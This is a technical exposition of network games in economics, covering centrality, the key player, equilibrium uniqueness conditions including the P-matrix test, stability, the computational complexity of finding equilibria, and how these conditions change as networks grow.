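Complements amplify the pattern of effort changes with the highest eigenvalue, so the lowest eigenvalue does not matter here. On the complete network, all agents change effort in the same direction in this pattern, and its eigenvalue is N − 1. Bramoullé and Kranton cover both substitutes and complements with one condition by including the sign of the influence in the matrix. For complements the matrix is −δG, and its lowest eigenvalue is −δλmax(G).

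### How a change in one agent's cost spreads

Suppose a subsidy lowers agent j's cost by one unit for each unit of effort, which raises a_j by 1. Since x = (I − δG)⁻¹a, each agent i's effort rises by m_ij, the entry of the inverse matrix in row i and column j. For the line with δ = 0.4, the inverse is

```
1.24  0.59  0.24
0.59  1.47  0.59
0.24  0.59  1.24
```

A subsidy to agent 1 raises that agent's effort by 1.24, of which 0.24 is feedback from the others. It also raises the middle agent's effort by 0.59 and the far agent's by 0.24. The total increase, 2.06, is the sum of the column and equals agent 1's centrality. A subsidy to the middle agent raises total effort by 2.65.

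On a directed network, an agent's row total and column total can differ widely. In the one-way line, where only the middle agent influences others, the row totals are 1.4, 1 and 1.4, and the column totals are 1, 1.8 and 1. The middle agent therefore does the least, but subsidizing it raises total effort the most. "Bonacich centrality" can refer to either total. Ballester and colleagues use the row total. *Networks, Shocks, and Systemic Risk* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) uses the column total because it studies how a shock to one agent affects the whole economy.

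The same equations describe firms that buy inputs from one another, if each firm spends a fixed share of its costs on each input. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the logarithm of each firm's output depends linearly on the logarithms of its suppliers' outputs. The inverse matrix, which economists call the Leontief matrix, gives the effect of one firm's productivity on every other firm's output.

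For nonlinear responses, the matrix still gives the effect of small shocks, with the slope of the response at the equilibrium in place of δ. If all column totals are equal, whose shocks matter most depends on the curvature of the response. With concave responses, Acemoglu and colleagues find that a small negative shock does more damage when it hits an agent whose influence is concentrated on a few others. A concave response falls more than proportionally when the aggregate falls a lot, so one large drop does more damage than several small ones. Convex responses reverse the ranking.

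For substitutes, the inverse is (I + KG)⁻¹, and the terms for paths with an odd number of links are negative. On the line with K = 0.4, the entries are the same as above, except that the four entries of 0.59 become −0.59. A subsidy to agent 1 reduces the middle agent's effort, which leads the far agent to increase its own. Bramoullé and Kranton note that direct and indirect effects reinforce each other in this way on two-sided networks. On other networks they can partly cancel, because the same two agents may be connected by both paths with an even number of links and paths with an odd number.

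### The key player

Ballester and colleagues use the name "key player" for the agent whose removal would reduce total effort the most. They show that, on a symmetric network with a_i = 1 and γ = 0, removing agent i lowers total effort by

b_i²/m_ii.

Total effort is the sum over all paths in the network. Removing agent i deletes the paths that visit i. We can split each of these paths at its first visit to i.

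- From that point on, it can be any path that begins at i. These add up to b_i.
- The parts before the first visit, over all starting points, add up to b_i/m_ii. All paths that end at i add up to b_i, but this total also includes loops from i back to itself. Those loops contribute a factor of m_ii, so we divide by it.

On the line, the formula gives 2.65²/1.47, or 4.76, for the middle agent. This matches the drop in the total when that agent is removed, from 6.76 to 2, since each end then plays 1. Removing an end agent instead reduces the total by 3.43.

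In this case the key player is also the most central player. Ballester and colleagues give an example with eleven players where the two differ. The network has two groups of five, in which every member is linked to all the others in their group, and a bridge player linked to two members of each group.

| Player | Links | Effort, δ = 0.1 | Loss if removed | Effort, δ = 0.2 | Loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
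| Bridge | 4 | 1.75 | 2.92 | 8.33 | 41.67 |
| Group member linked to the bridge | 5 | 1.88 | 3.28 | 9.17 | 40.33 |
| Other group member | 4 | 1.72 | 2.79 | 7.78 | 32.67 |

At δ = 0.2, the bridge player does less than the four players linked to it, but removing it reduces total effort more than removing any one of them. Without the bridge, the groups no longer raise each other's effort, and everyone in them plays 5. More of a group member's centrality comes from paths that return to that member. m_ii, which measures these paths, is 2.08 for a member linked to the bridge and 1.67 for the bridge. In a model of delinquency among American adolescents, *Criminal Networks*, by Lee, Liu and colleagues, also finds that the key player need not be the most active offender.

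The best player to remove is not always the best one to subsidize. At δ = 0.2, a subsidy raises total effort by 9.17 times its amount if it goes to a group member linked to the bridge player, but by only 8.33 times if it goes to the bridge player.

The planner cannot find the best pair to remove by choosing one player at a time. If the bridge player is removed first, total effort is still 35 after the second removal. Removing the best pair, one linked member from each group, leaves only 24.4.

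### Concave responses with a positive starting level

With a cap on effort, the condition δλmax < 1 is much stricter than uniqueness requires. Belhaj, Bramoullé and Deroïan (2014), in *Network games under strategic complementarities*, prove uniqueness for bounded efforts and concave responses without limiting the strength of influence. Suppose that each strategy is a single number and each agent's best response B_i(z_i)

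- never falls when z_i rises,
- is continuous, concave and bounded above, and
- is positive at z_i = 0.

Then there is exactly one equilibrium on any network with nonnegative weights.

Brouwer's theorem gives existence. For uniqueness, let x and y be two equilibria. All their entries are positive, because no agent ever plays less than B_i(0). Let t be the smallest of the ratios y_i/x_i, and suppose t < 1. Every agent's aggregate in y is then at least t times its aggregate in x. Write z_i for agent i's aggregate in x. Because the responses are increasing and concave,

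y_i ≥ B_i(tz_i) ≥ tB_i(z_i) + (1 − t)B_i(0) > tx_i.

So every ratio y_i/x_i is greater than t, which is impossible because t is one of these ratios. Hence t is at least 1, and no agent exerts less effort in y than in x. The same argument with x and y exchanged shows that no agent exerts less effort in x than in y, so x and y are equal.

In the linear game with a cap L, the best response is a_i + δz_i up to L, which is concave and, if a_i > 0, positive at zero. The line with δ = 0.8 and a cap of 10 therefore has only one equilibrium, (9, 10, 9). Boundedness matters only for existence, so a game with positive private benefits has at most one equilibrium even without a cap. Without the cap, the eigenvalue condition determines whether an equilibrium exists.

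The positive starting level is necessary. On the complete network with δ = 1/(N − 1), a = 0 and a cap, the responses are increasing, concave and bounded, but every equal profile up to the cap is an equilibrium. Strict concavity alone does not guarantee uniqueness. If two agents each respond with the square root of the other's effort, both (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equilibria. Kennan (2001), in *Uniqueness of Positive Fixed Points for Increasing Concave Functions on Rn*, shows that at most one fixed point can be positive in such cases. If each response rises by 0.1, zero is no longer an equilibrium, and both agents play 1.19 in the only equilibrium that remains.

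A cap can also change how agents rank by effort. In their 2012 working paper, Belhaj and colleagues find that effort need not follow centrality when network effects are large. One example is a network made up of a hub with six neighbours and a separate triangle, with δ = 0.3 and a_i = 1. Without a cap, the hub plays 6.09, its neighbours 2.83 and the agents in the triangle 2.5. With a cap of 3, the hub plays 3 and its neighbours drop to 1.9, below the agents in the triangle, who stay at 2.5. According to Bramoullé and Kranton, even with a cap, if agents have the same private benefit and all of agent i's neighbours are also neighbours of agent j, then i never does more than j.

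Agents at the cap also stop shocks from spreading. At (9, 10, 9), a small subsidy to agent 1 raises only its own effort. The middle agent stays at the cap, so the far agent has no reason to change its effort. One therefore computes the response to a small shock using the inverse matrix for only the agents strictly between their limits.

### An S-shaped response

Many activities become attractive only once enough neighbours take part. Suppose two agents influence each other with weight 1, and each has the best response

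B(z) = 0.6 + 8.4z²/(20 + z²).

The best-response function equals 0.6 at 0, always rises and never reaches 9, but it is S-shaped: its slope first increases and then decreases. The game has three equilibria, in which both agents play 1, both play 2 or both play 6. The slope is 1.17 at 2, so small deviations from that equilibrium grow as the agents repeatedly best respond, and it is below 1 at the other two. All three equilibria persist, slightly shifted, if the value at 0 is anywhere between about 0.27 and 0.65.

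Some S-shaped responses still give a single equilibrium. The uniqueness proof uses concavity only to show that B_i(tz) > tB_i(z) for t between 0 and 1, which holds whenever the ratio B_i(z)/z falls as z rises. In the example, this ratio falls everywhere if the starting level is above 1.05. With a starting level of 1.1, both agents play 7.13, and a game with this response has a single equilibrium on every network. The published theorem of Belhaj and colleagues also covers some responses that are not concave. Zenou and Zhou, in *Network Games Made Simple*, instead rewrite the equilibrium conditions of many nonlinear games so that a potential function exists.

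The linear-quadratic game can also have an S-shaped response if private benefits are negative. With a_i = −1, δ = 2 and efforts between 0 and 3, the response stays at 0, rises with slope 2, then stays at 3. Two linked agents therefore have three equilibria, in which both play 0, both play 1 or both play 3.

### Responses that never amplify differences

Acemoglu and colleagues allow responses of any increasing shape but limit their slope. In their model, each agent's incoming weights add up to one, and all agents have the same continuous, increasing response function f:

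x_i = f(z_i + ε_i),

where ε_i is a shock to agent i. They assume that |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ β|u − v| for all u and v, with β ≤ 1. If β = 1, f must also be bounded. Then an equilibrium exists for all shocks, and it is unique for all shocks outside a set of measure zero. If the shocks have a continuous joint distribution, the probability of more than one equilibrium is therefore zero.

For β < 1, the best responses are a contraction, as they are under the row-sum condition, so the equilibrium is unique for every shock. The new case is β = 1. Assume that every agent influences every other, directly or through others, and suppose that x and y are two equilibria for the same shocks.

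1. Let e_i be the size of the difference between x_i and y_i. Since f does not amplify differences, e_i is at most the weighted average of the e_j of i's neighbours.
2. There are positive weights q_i for which the q-weighted sum of these averages equals the q-weighted sum of the e_i themselves. No e_i can therefore be strictly below its average.
3. An agent with the largest difference must then have neighbours with equally large differences, and so must they. So all differences have the same size c. They also have the same sign, since otherwise some would cancel in an average.
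4. One equilibrium is thus the other plus c for every agent. This is possible only if f has slope exactly 1 over the whole range between each agent's two aggregates. There f(u) = u + h_i for some constant h_i.
5. In the equilibrium conditions x_i = z_i + ε_i + h_i, the q-weighted sums of the x_i and the z_i cancel. What remains is Σ q_i ε_i = −Σ q_i h_i. A function can have only countably many separate stretches of slope 1, so the weighted sum of the shocks must hit one of countably many values.

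The complete network with δ = 1/(N − 1) and a cap is one of these exceptional cases, with the private benefits a_i as the shocks. It has infinitely many equilibria when a = 0, but only one whenever the a_i do not sum to zero.

Even when the equilibrium is unique in this sense, a small change in a shock can change it greatly. Suppose two agents each set their effort equal to the other's effort plus their own shock, with efforts restricted to between 0 and 1. If the first agent's shock is 0.001 and the second's is zero, the only equilibrium is (1, 1), but changing the first shock to −0.001 makes it (0, 0).

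Acemoglu and colleagues apply the theorem to banks that owe each other money. A bank that cannot pay its debts in full pays out all its cash, so each extra dollar it receives raises its payments by a dollar until its debts are paid. Its payments are therefore a bounded response with slope 1. In their model, all banks have equal total claims and debts, so the payments can be indeterminate only if the banks' outside assets and shocks sum to exactly zero.

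## Several equilibria, and the exact test for uniqueness

The norm and eigenvalue conditions are sufficient for a single equilibrium but not necessary. The linear-quadratic game with nonnegative efforts has an exact test, which is satisfied if and only if the equilibrium is unique for every possible choice of private benefits. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016) derived this test in *Provision of Public Goods on Networks* by writing the game as a linear complementarity problem.

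### The complementarity form

Let w_i = x_i + K_i z_i − a_i be agent i's marginal cost. By the variational inequality, w_i is zero in equilibrium for an active agent (x_i > 0) and nonnegative for an inactive one (x_i = 0). With M = I + KG, an equilibrium is therefore a list x for which

x ≥ 0, w = Mx − a ≥ 0, and x_i w_i = 0 for every agent i.

In each place, at least one of the lists x and w has a zero.

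If we knew which agents were active, we would only have to solve linear equations to find their efforts. But with N agents, there are 2^N possible sets of active agents.

### The P-matrix test

The game has exactly one equilibrium for every list of private benefits a if and only if M is a P-matrix, meaning a matrix whose principal minors are all positive.

To see why, suppose the agents' efforts change by d, so that their marginal costs change by Md. We say that M *reverses* d if no agent's effort and marginal cost move in the same direction, that is, if d_i(Md)_i ≤ 0 for every i. E.-Nagy and Végh (2026), in *Handicap reduction for linear complementarity problems*, use the standard lemma that M is a P-matrix exactly when it reverses only d = 0. Both directions have short proofs.

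- Suppose M reverses some nonzero d. Keep only the agents with d_i ≠ 0, and call their part of the matrix M_S. For each of them (Md)_i = −t_i d_i with t_i ≥ 0, so adding the t_i to the diagonal of M_S gives a matrix with determinant zero. But that determinant is a sum of principal minors of M, each multiplied by some of the t_i, plus the determinant of M_S itself. If all the minors were positive, the sum would be too.
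- Suppose instead that some principal minor is zero or negative. It is the product of the eigenvalues of its submatrix, and complex eigenvalues come in pairs with a positive product. So at least one eigenvalue is real and not positive. M reverses the corresponding eigenvector, once we fill in zeros for the other agents.

Now let x and y be two equilibria of the same game, with marginal costs w and v. Multiplying out, and using x_i w_i = y_i v_i = 0, gives

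(x_i − y_i)(w_i − v_i) = −x_i v_i − y_i w_i ≤ 0.

Since w − v = M(x − y), M reverses the sign of x − y. A P-matrix does not reverse the sign of any nonzero vector, so if M is a P-matrix, x and y must be equal. An equilibrium also exists in that case, because a linear operator with a P-matrix has the uniform P-property and the set of nonnegative efforts is a box.

If M is not a P-matrix, we can construct a game with two equilibria. Take a nonzero d that M reverses, and let x contain its positive entries and y the absolute values of its negative entries, with zeros elsewhere. Set each a_i to the smaller of (Mx)_i and (My)_i. Then x and y are both equilibria. On the line with K = 0.8, M reverses the "ends against middle" pattern (1, −√2, 1), which gives x = (1, 0, 1), y = (0, 1.41, 0) and a = (1, 1.41, 1). For substitutes, M has no negative entries, so this construction does not require any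 private benefit a_i to be negative.

With complements the game may instead have no equilibrium, as on the line with K = −0.8 when every a_i is 1. When every a_i is −1, there are two equilibria, (0, 0, 0) and (6.43, 9.29, 6.43). Naghizadeh and Liu show that, with complements, an equilibrium exists for all private benefits exactly when the spectral radius of KG is below 1, and that the equilibrium is then unique.

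### Symmetric and directed networks

A symmetric matrix M is a P-matrix if and only if it is positive definite. If M is positive definite, so is every principal submatrix, and all their determinants are positive. If M is not positive definite, it has a real eigenvalue λ ≤ 0 with an eigenvector d. Then d_i(Md)_i = λd_i² ≤ 0 for every i, so M reverses d and is not a P-matrix.

For substitutes with a common K on a symmetric network, the exact condition for uniqueness is therefore K|λmin(G)| < 1. Bramoullé and colleagues had proved that this condition is sufficient. Naghizadeh and Liu add that no weaker condition on K and the network guarantees uniqueness for all private benefits.

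When sensitivities differ but are all positive, dividing row i of M by K_i multiplies each minor by a positive number. The earlier condition for this case, that K⁻¹ + G is positive definite, is therefore also exact.

On directed networks, the P-matrix test accepts more games than positive definiteness does. With two agents and links of weight 1, the only principal minor that can fail to be positive is 1 − K_1K_2. A one-way link always passes, because one sensitivity is zero. A pair in which one agent wants to match and the other wants to differ also passes, because K_1K_2 is negative. Each of the earlier tests for directed networks failed to accept one of these cases at high strengths.

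A one-way ring, in which each agent responds only to the agent before it, shows how the signs matter over longer loops. With substitutes of strength K, the full determinant is 1 + K³ for three agents and 1 − K⁴ for four. The minor of any smaller group is 1, because the group contains no closed loop of influence. The ring of three therefore has a single equilibrium at any strength, while the ring of four passes the test only for K below 1. In the ring of three, if one agent does more, the next does less, the third does more, and the first then has a reason to do less. The ring of four adds another reversal, which gives the first agent a reason to do still more. The spectral radius of G is 1 in both rings, so a test based on it gives the same result for both.

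The complementarity form also applies to several public goods. Rébillé and Richefort use a nonlinear version, which becomes linear when benefits and costs are quadratic. Each person's contribution to each good is then treated as a separate agent, and M is the sum of one part for the influence of other contributors and another for the person's own rising costs. Suppose people influence each other equally, the weights on others' contributions to each good add up to less than 1, and benefits are equally curved. Then the first part is positive definite and the second has no negative eigenvalues, so M is positive definite and the equilibrium is unique however many goods each person supports. Rébillé and Richefort's theorem for general costs allows only two goods per person.

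### The line just past the threshold

On the three-agent line with K = 0.8, the single-agent minors are 1, the two-agent minors are 0.36, 1 and 0.36, and the determinant is 1 − 2 × 0.64 = −0.28. The determinant is negative, so the matrix fails the test, but with a = (1, 1, 1) the only equilibrium is still (1, 0, 1).

With a = (0.9, 1.3, 0.9) there are three:

- (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), in which everyone is active. Each end wants 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the middle agent wants 1.3 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.5.
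- (0.9, 0, 0.9). The ends supply the middle agent with 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44, more than the 1.3 it wants.
- (0, 1.3, 0). The middle agent supplies each end with 1.04, more than the 0.9 it wants.

We can work out exactly which private benefits give several equilibria. Let the ends have a private benefit of 1 and the middle agent m. The middle agent stays inactive while the ends play 1 if m is at most 2K. The ends stay inactive while the middle agent plays m if Km is at least 1, so m must be at least 1/K. Both are possible when

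1/K ≤ m ≤ 2K.

At K = 0.8, this range runs from 1.25 to 1.6. The game with equal private benefits has m = 1, which is outside the range, and the game with three equilibria has m = 1.44, which is inside it. At K = 0.6, the lower limit (1.67) exceeds the upper limit (1.2), so no value of m satisfies both. For m between 1.2 and 1.67, everyone is active instead. The two limits are equal when 2K² = 1, which gives the threshold K = 1/√2.

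Failing the test therefore means that *some* private benefits produce more than one equilibrium, or none. A researcher who knows the private benefits, a, must still check whether that particular game has a unique equilibrium. Naghizadeh and Liu's theorem is easy to misread on this point because it omits "for every a", which they specify only when setting up the problem.

Stars give more extreme examples. If a star has 100 outer agents, its lowest eigenvalue is −10 and the threshold is K = 0.1. But Bramoullé and colleagues find that, when every a_i is 1, a star has only one equilibrium for every K below 1. In the star with 100 outer agents, the outer agents play 1 and the centre plays 0 in that equilibrium if K is at least 0.01.

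On networks where all agents have the same number k of neighbours, equal private benefits do not help in this way. When every a_i is 1, everyone playing 1/(1 + kK) is an equilibrium at any strength K. Past the threshold, the minimum of the potential function is a second equilibrium, in which at least one agent is inactive. The two-sided network of two groups of three has three equilibria for K between 1/3 and 1. In one, everyone plays 1/(1 + 3K), and in the other two, one group plays 1 and the other plays 0.

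### Contributors and free-riders

In the public-goods interpretation of the game, the new equilibria divide people into contributors and free-riders. Bramoullé and Kranton described this pattern in 2007 for K = 1, where a neighbour's contribution is as good as one's own. An *independent set* is a group of agents with no links to one another. It is *maximal* if every agent outside it is linked to at least one member.

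Suppose every a_i is 1. Then it is an equilibrium for the members of a maximal independent set to play 1 and everyone else to play 0. The members receive nothing from their neighbours, so each wants to supply the full unit. Each outsider receives at least one unit and has no reason to add to it. Every equilibrium in which all efforts are 0 or 1 has this form. On a line of four agents, the three such equilibria are (1, 0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 1).

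The pattern changes as soon as K falls below 1. A free-rider with c contributing neighbours receives cK, so it needs at least 1/K of them. At K = 0.8 that means two, and none of the three patterns on the four-agent line provides every free-rider with two. Bramoullé and colleagues find these equilibria instead, for K between 0.618 and 1:

- Everyone is active. At K = 0.8 the efforts are about (0.86, 0.17, 0.17, 0.86).
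- One end plays 1, its neighbour plays 0, and the remaining two agents share the work, each playing 1/(1 + K). At K = 0.8 this is (1, 0, 0.56, 0.56), and its mirror image is also an equilibrium.

Bonacich centrality still describes behaviour in such mixed equilibria, but only within the network of active agents. The formula x = (I + KG)⁻¹a applies to this smaller network, which excludes the free-riders.

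### Which equilibria are stable

Suppose each agent continuously moves towards its best response, at a speed equal to its distance from that response. An equilibrium is stable if the agents return to it after any sufficiently small disturbance.

On the line with K = 0.8, a small disturbance to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) can grow. If the middle agent raises its effort to 0.51, each end agent's best response becomes 0.492. Once the ends move there, the middle agent's best response is 0.513, which is further from 0.5 than 0.51 was. The agents keep drifting away until either the ends or the middle agent has stopped contributing.

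At (0.9, 0, 0.9), a small disturbance cannot grow, because the middle agent has more than it needs and stays at zero, and the ends have no link to each other. More generally, only the links among active agents, denoted G_A, can carry a small disturbance. Bramoullé and colleagues prove that an equilibrium is stable if and only if K|λmin(G_A)| < 1, provided that every inactive agent has a strictly positive marginal cost.

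| Equilibrium | Total effort | λmin(G_A) | Stable at K = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | −1.41 | No |
| (0.9, 0, 0.9) | 1.8 | 0 | Yes |
| (0, 1.3, 0) | 1.3 | 0 | Yes |

Past the threshold, every stable equilibrium therefore has at least one inactive agent. Economists who study only the equilibrium in which similar agents behave alike may be studying an unstable one. In the network of two groups of three with K = 0.4, the equilibrium in which everyone plays 0.45 is unstable, while the equilibria in which only one group is active are stable.

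If an equilibrium is stable, no other equilibrium has an active set contained in its active set. This shows, without computing eigenvalues, that (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is not stable, because the other two equilibria use only some of its active agents. For all but finitely many values of K, the minimum of the potential is a stable equilibrium, so at least one exists. If efforts also have an upper limit, the same stability test works with agents strictly between their limits in place of the active agents.

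These results assume symmetric influence. On a symmetric network a unique equilibrium is always stable, but on a directed one it can be unstable. In the one-way ring of three with K = 3 and a_i = 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to play ¼. A small disturbance from this equilibrium grows as it travels round the ring, as it does for any K above 2.

### How many equilibria there can be

Once we fix the set of active agents, their efforts solve a system of linear equations. The system has at most one solution unless its determinant is zero, which happens for only finitely many K. So for almost every K, a game with N agents has at most 2^N equilibria.

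The number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of agents. For example, ten separate copies of the line with K = 0.8 and a = (0.9, 1.3, 0.9) contain 30 agents. Each copy has three equilibria, two of them stable, and the copies do not affect one another, so the whole network has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 equilibria, of which 2¹⁰ = 1,024 are stable. Connecting the copies with sufficiently weak links shifts each equilibrium slightly but does not eliminate any, because no agent is exactly on the margin between contributing and not contributing.

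Bramoullé and colleagues give a procedure that finds all the equilibria for almost every K. For each possible set of active agents, it solves for their efforts and checks that none is negative and that no inactive agent wants to contribute. This takes exponential time, as must any procedure that lists all the equilibria when there are exponentially many. Finding one particular equilibrium can also be hard. At K = 1, the all-or-nothing equilibrium with the most contributors corresponds to a largest independent set, which is NP-hard to find.

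### The cost of running the test

For a symmetric matrix, Gaussian elimination checks positive definiteness in time that grows as N³. For complements, computing the spectral radius is enough. A general matrix has 2^N − 1 principal minors, more than a billion for 30 agents, and there is probably no much faster method that always works. Coxson proved in 1994 that recognising P-matrices is coNP-complete, so no algorithm can always decide the question in polynomial time unless P = NP. A failure is easy to confirm, however, given a group of agents whose minor is not positive. Coxson's result is for matrices with entries of either sign, which correspond to directed networks that may mix substitutes and complements.

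*Newton Steps are Faster for Linear Complementarity Problems* (Ma, Végh and Vladu, 2026) shows that even a relaxed version of the test is coNP-hard. The relaxed test must accept every P-matrix and reject every matrix with a negative principal minor, but it may give either answer when the smallest principal minor is exactly zero.

An equilibrium can be hard to find even when it is unique. Lemke's algorithm, which moves from one candidate active set to another, always reaches it for a P-matrix but may take very many steps. As of November 2026, Ma and colleagues report no polynomial-time algorithm for P-matrices in general. The problem is unlikely to be NP-hard, because that would imply NP = coNP.

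The number of steps the best general methods need depends on how far M is from being monotone. M is monotone if the terms d_i(Md)_i have a nonnegative sum for every d. The *handicap number* κ is the smallest nonnegative number for which multiplying the positive terms by 1 + 4κ makes the sum nonnegative for every d. It is zero for a monotone game and 5/16 for two agents with a one-way link of strength 3. Since 1991, the standard interior-point methods had required a number of steps that grows in proportion to κ. Ma and colleagues reduce this growth to the square root of κ without changing the basic steps of the method.

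The handicap κ can be exponentially large even in a trivial game. Suppose agents stand in a queue and each raises its effort one for one with everyone ahead of it. This game is easy to solve by starting at the front, but κ grows exponentially with the length of the queue. E.-Nagy and Végh show that suitable weights on the agents, which Rosen used to prove uniqueness, reduce it to zero. Their algorithm searches for good weights while it runs, and its running time depends on the smallest handicap that any weights can achieve. Weights can't always remove the handicap. E.-Nagy and Végh give an example with three agents in a ring, each with a substitute of strength α on one side and a complement of strength 1 on the other. The game passes the P-matrix test, but for α above 3 the handicap is at least (α − 3)/8 under any weights.

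Discounted stochastic games, in which two players move through a sequence of states and value early payoffs more, can be rewritten as P-matrix problems and seemed to be among the hardest special cases. Ma and colleagues note that in 2026 Soleymani and Farina, and separately an AI company, announced quasipolynomial algorithms for these games. Such algorithms are much faster than exponential ones, but they don't settle the general P-matrix problem, because there is no known way to turn every P-matrix problem into a stochastic game.

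### Finding an equilibrium when there may be several

At K = 1 on an undirected network with equal private benefits, we can easily find one equilibrium by going through the agents in any order and making each a contributor unless it already has a contributing neighbour. The contributors then form a maximal independent set.

This method fails on directed networks, because an agent added later may supply an earlier contributor. An equilibrium always exists by Brouwer's theorem, but Papadimitriou and Peng (2021), in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks*, prove that finding one is PPAD-complete, so an efficient replacement is unlikely. PPAD is a class of problems in which a fixed-point argument of this kind guarantees a solution, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest of them. Finding efforts that are all close to best responses is just as hard if the permitted error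 shrinks polynomially as the network grows.

The proof links network games to two-player games in which each player names an agent. A player who names i has a cost of 1 if the opponent names i or someone who influences i, and 0 otherwise. Suppose x is an equilibrium of the public-goods game, and both players name agents at random with probabilities proportional to the agents' efforts in x. Every agent receives at least one unit in total, counting its own effort, and each contributor receives exactly one. Naming a contributor therefore minimises a player's expected cost, so neither player can do better. An algorithm for the network game would thus also solve these two-player games, which include versions of games already known to be PPAD-hard.

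If each agent can only buy the good or not, there may be no equilibrium without randomizing, as with the two neighbours and the gadget. A one-way ring of three has none, because each agent buys exactly when the one before it does not, and following this rule around the ring would require the first agent to buy exactly when it does not. Papadimitriou and Peng prove that deciding whether an equilibrium without randomizing exists is NP-complete when one supplier is enough. Randomized equilibria are PPAD-hard to find. Do Dinh and Hollender (2024) extend this hardness to every nontrivial approximation in *Tight Inapproximability of Nash Equilibria in Public Goods Games*.

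When a directed network is close to a tree, however, Papadimitriou and Peng's algorithm finds approximate equilibria in polynomial time, for both divisible and indivisible goods. It divides the network into small overlapping groups, records which rounded efforts are possible in each, and combines these records from the outer branches inwards.

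## How the uniqueness conditions change as the population grows

Each of the norm and eigenvalue conditions compares κ1/κ2, which depends on the costs, with a single measure of the network. If new agents keep joining while κ1 and κ2 stay the same, a condition holds at every population size only if its network measure stays below κ1/κ2. Whether it does depends on how the new agents link to everyone else.

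Keeping κ1 and κ2 fixed is an assumption, because κ2 tends to rise as more people join if sensitivities have no upper bound. The examples below use the linear-quadratic game with the same K for everyone, so κ1 is 1 and κ2 is |K|, the strength of influence.

### Six networks

Short calculations give the three measures for complete networks, rings and stars. The formulas for random networks come from random matrix theory and are approximations for large N. A random regular network is drawn with equal probability from all networks in which every agent has d neighbours. In a dense random network, each pair of agents is linked with a fixed probability p.

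Krivelevich and Sudakov survey the eigenvalues of both dense and regular networks in *Pseudo-random graphs*. The formulas for dense networks come from Füredi and Komlós's *The Eigenvalues of Random Symmetric Matrices* (1981). For regular networks, Huang, McKenzie and Yau locate the lowest eigenvalue very precisely in *Ramanujan Property and Edge Universality of Random Regular Graphs* (2024).

| Network of N agents, links of weight 1 | ‖G‖2 | ‖G‖∞ | λmin(G) | Source |
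|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | N − 1 | N − 1 | −1 | Parise and Ozdaglar |
| Ring | 2 | 2 | −2 for even N, slightly above −2 for odd N | Direct calculation |
| Undirected star | √(N − 1) | N − 1 | −√(N − 1) | Direct calculation |
| Directed star, centre influences the rest | √(N − 1) | 1 | not used | Parise and Ozdaglar |
| Random regular | d | d | about −2√(d − 1) | Krivelevich and Sudakov; Huang and colleagues |
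| Dense random | about Np | about Np | about −2√(p(1 − p)N) | Füredi and Komlós |

On the ring and the random regular network, agents do not gain links as the population grows. Any strength below 1/2 on the ring, or below 1/d on the random regular network, therefore satisfies the conditions at every N.

With complements of strength 0.01, the spectral-norm condition on a complete network is 0.01(N − 1) < 1, which holds for up to 100 agents. On an undirected star it is 0.01√(N − 1) < 1, which holds for up to 10,000. The row-sum condition fails on both networks with 101 or more agents, but it holds on the directed star for any number of followers.

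A uniqueness condition that only just holds is of little practical use, because small changes in private benefits can then move the equilibrium a lot. On the complete network with every private benefit a_i equal to 1, each agent's equilibrium effort is 1/(1 − 0.01(N − 1)), which is about 1.1 for N = 10, about 2.0 for N = 50 and 100 for N = 100. With 100 agents, raising every private benefit by 0.01 raises every agent's effort by 1. To keep the equilibrium from becoming this sensitive as N grows, κ1 − κ2‖G‖2 must stay above a positive constant that does not depend on N.

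For symmetric networks with unit weights, the spectral norm stays bounded as the population grows exactly when the maximum number of links per agent, Δ, stays bounded. *The largest eigenvalue of sparse random graphs* notes that the largest eigenvalue, which equals the spectral norm in these networks, always lies between the average number of links per agent and Δ. It is also at least √Δ, because the best-connected agent and its neighbours form a star.

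The uniqueness condition can tighten as the population grows even if the average number of neighbours stays low. Suppose a million agents form links at random, with an average of two each. The best-connected agent then has about 12 neighbours, so the largest eigenvalue is at least √12, or 3.46, and the condition allows complements a strength of at most 0.29. On a ring, where everyone has exactly two neighbours, the limit is 0.5. In the random network, the largest number of neighbours, Δ, keeps rising slowly with N, so the limit falls towards zero.

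### Substitutes on random networks

In a dense random network with N = 1,000 and p = 0.1, the largest eigenvalue is near 100 and the smallest near −19. The uniqueness conditions therefore allow complements a strength of up to about 0.01 and substitutes up to about 0.053, roughly five times as much.

The gap arises because an agent has about 100 neighbours. If they all raise their effort by 1, the agent's aggregate rises by 100. If some raise it by 1 and others lower it by 1, most of the changes cancel. The aggregate typically changes by about 10 when the rises and falls are random, and by only about 19 even when their pattern fits the network best.

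Since the largest eigenvalue grows in proportion to N and the smallest only in proportion to √N, the advantage of substitutes increases with the population. At p = 0.1 and strength 0.01, the uniqueness condition holds for complements up to about 1,000 agents and for substitutes up to about 28,000.

On large random regular networks, the strength limit for substitutes is about 1/(2√(d − 1)), whatever the value of N. When d = 10, this is 1/6, compared with 1/10 for complements. If the network is two-sided, the lowest eigenvalue is −10 and substitutes have no advantage. According to *Lecture Notes on Edge Universality for Random Regular Graphs* (2026), the lowest eigenvalue has, in absolute value, the same limiting distribution as the second largest, which is below 2√(d − 1) in about 83 per cent of large networks. A strength of exactly 1/6 therefore satisfies the uniqueness condition in about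 83 per cent of large networks with d = 10. A slightly smaller strength satisfies it in nearly all of them, because the deviations shrink roughly as N^(−2/3).

The complete network is unusual because λmin stays at −1 as its agents gain links. If an agent has k neighbours with no links among them, the network contains a star with k outer agents, so λmin is at most −√k. λmin can therefore stay bounded as agents gain links only if many of an agent's neighbours are linked to one another.

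### Three ways to set the weights

For a fixed population, doubling every weight and halving K leaves the game unchanged. But when N grows and K stays the same, the choice of weights becomes an assumption about how people influence one another.

With unit weights, a new neighbour has as much influence as each existing one and does not reduce theirs. Unit weights suit the farmers because each additional field they can see gives them another trial to learn from.

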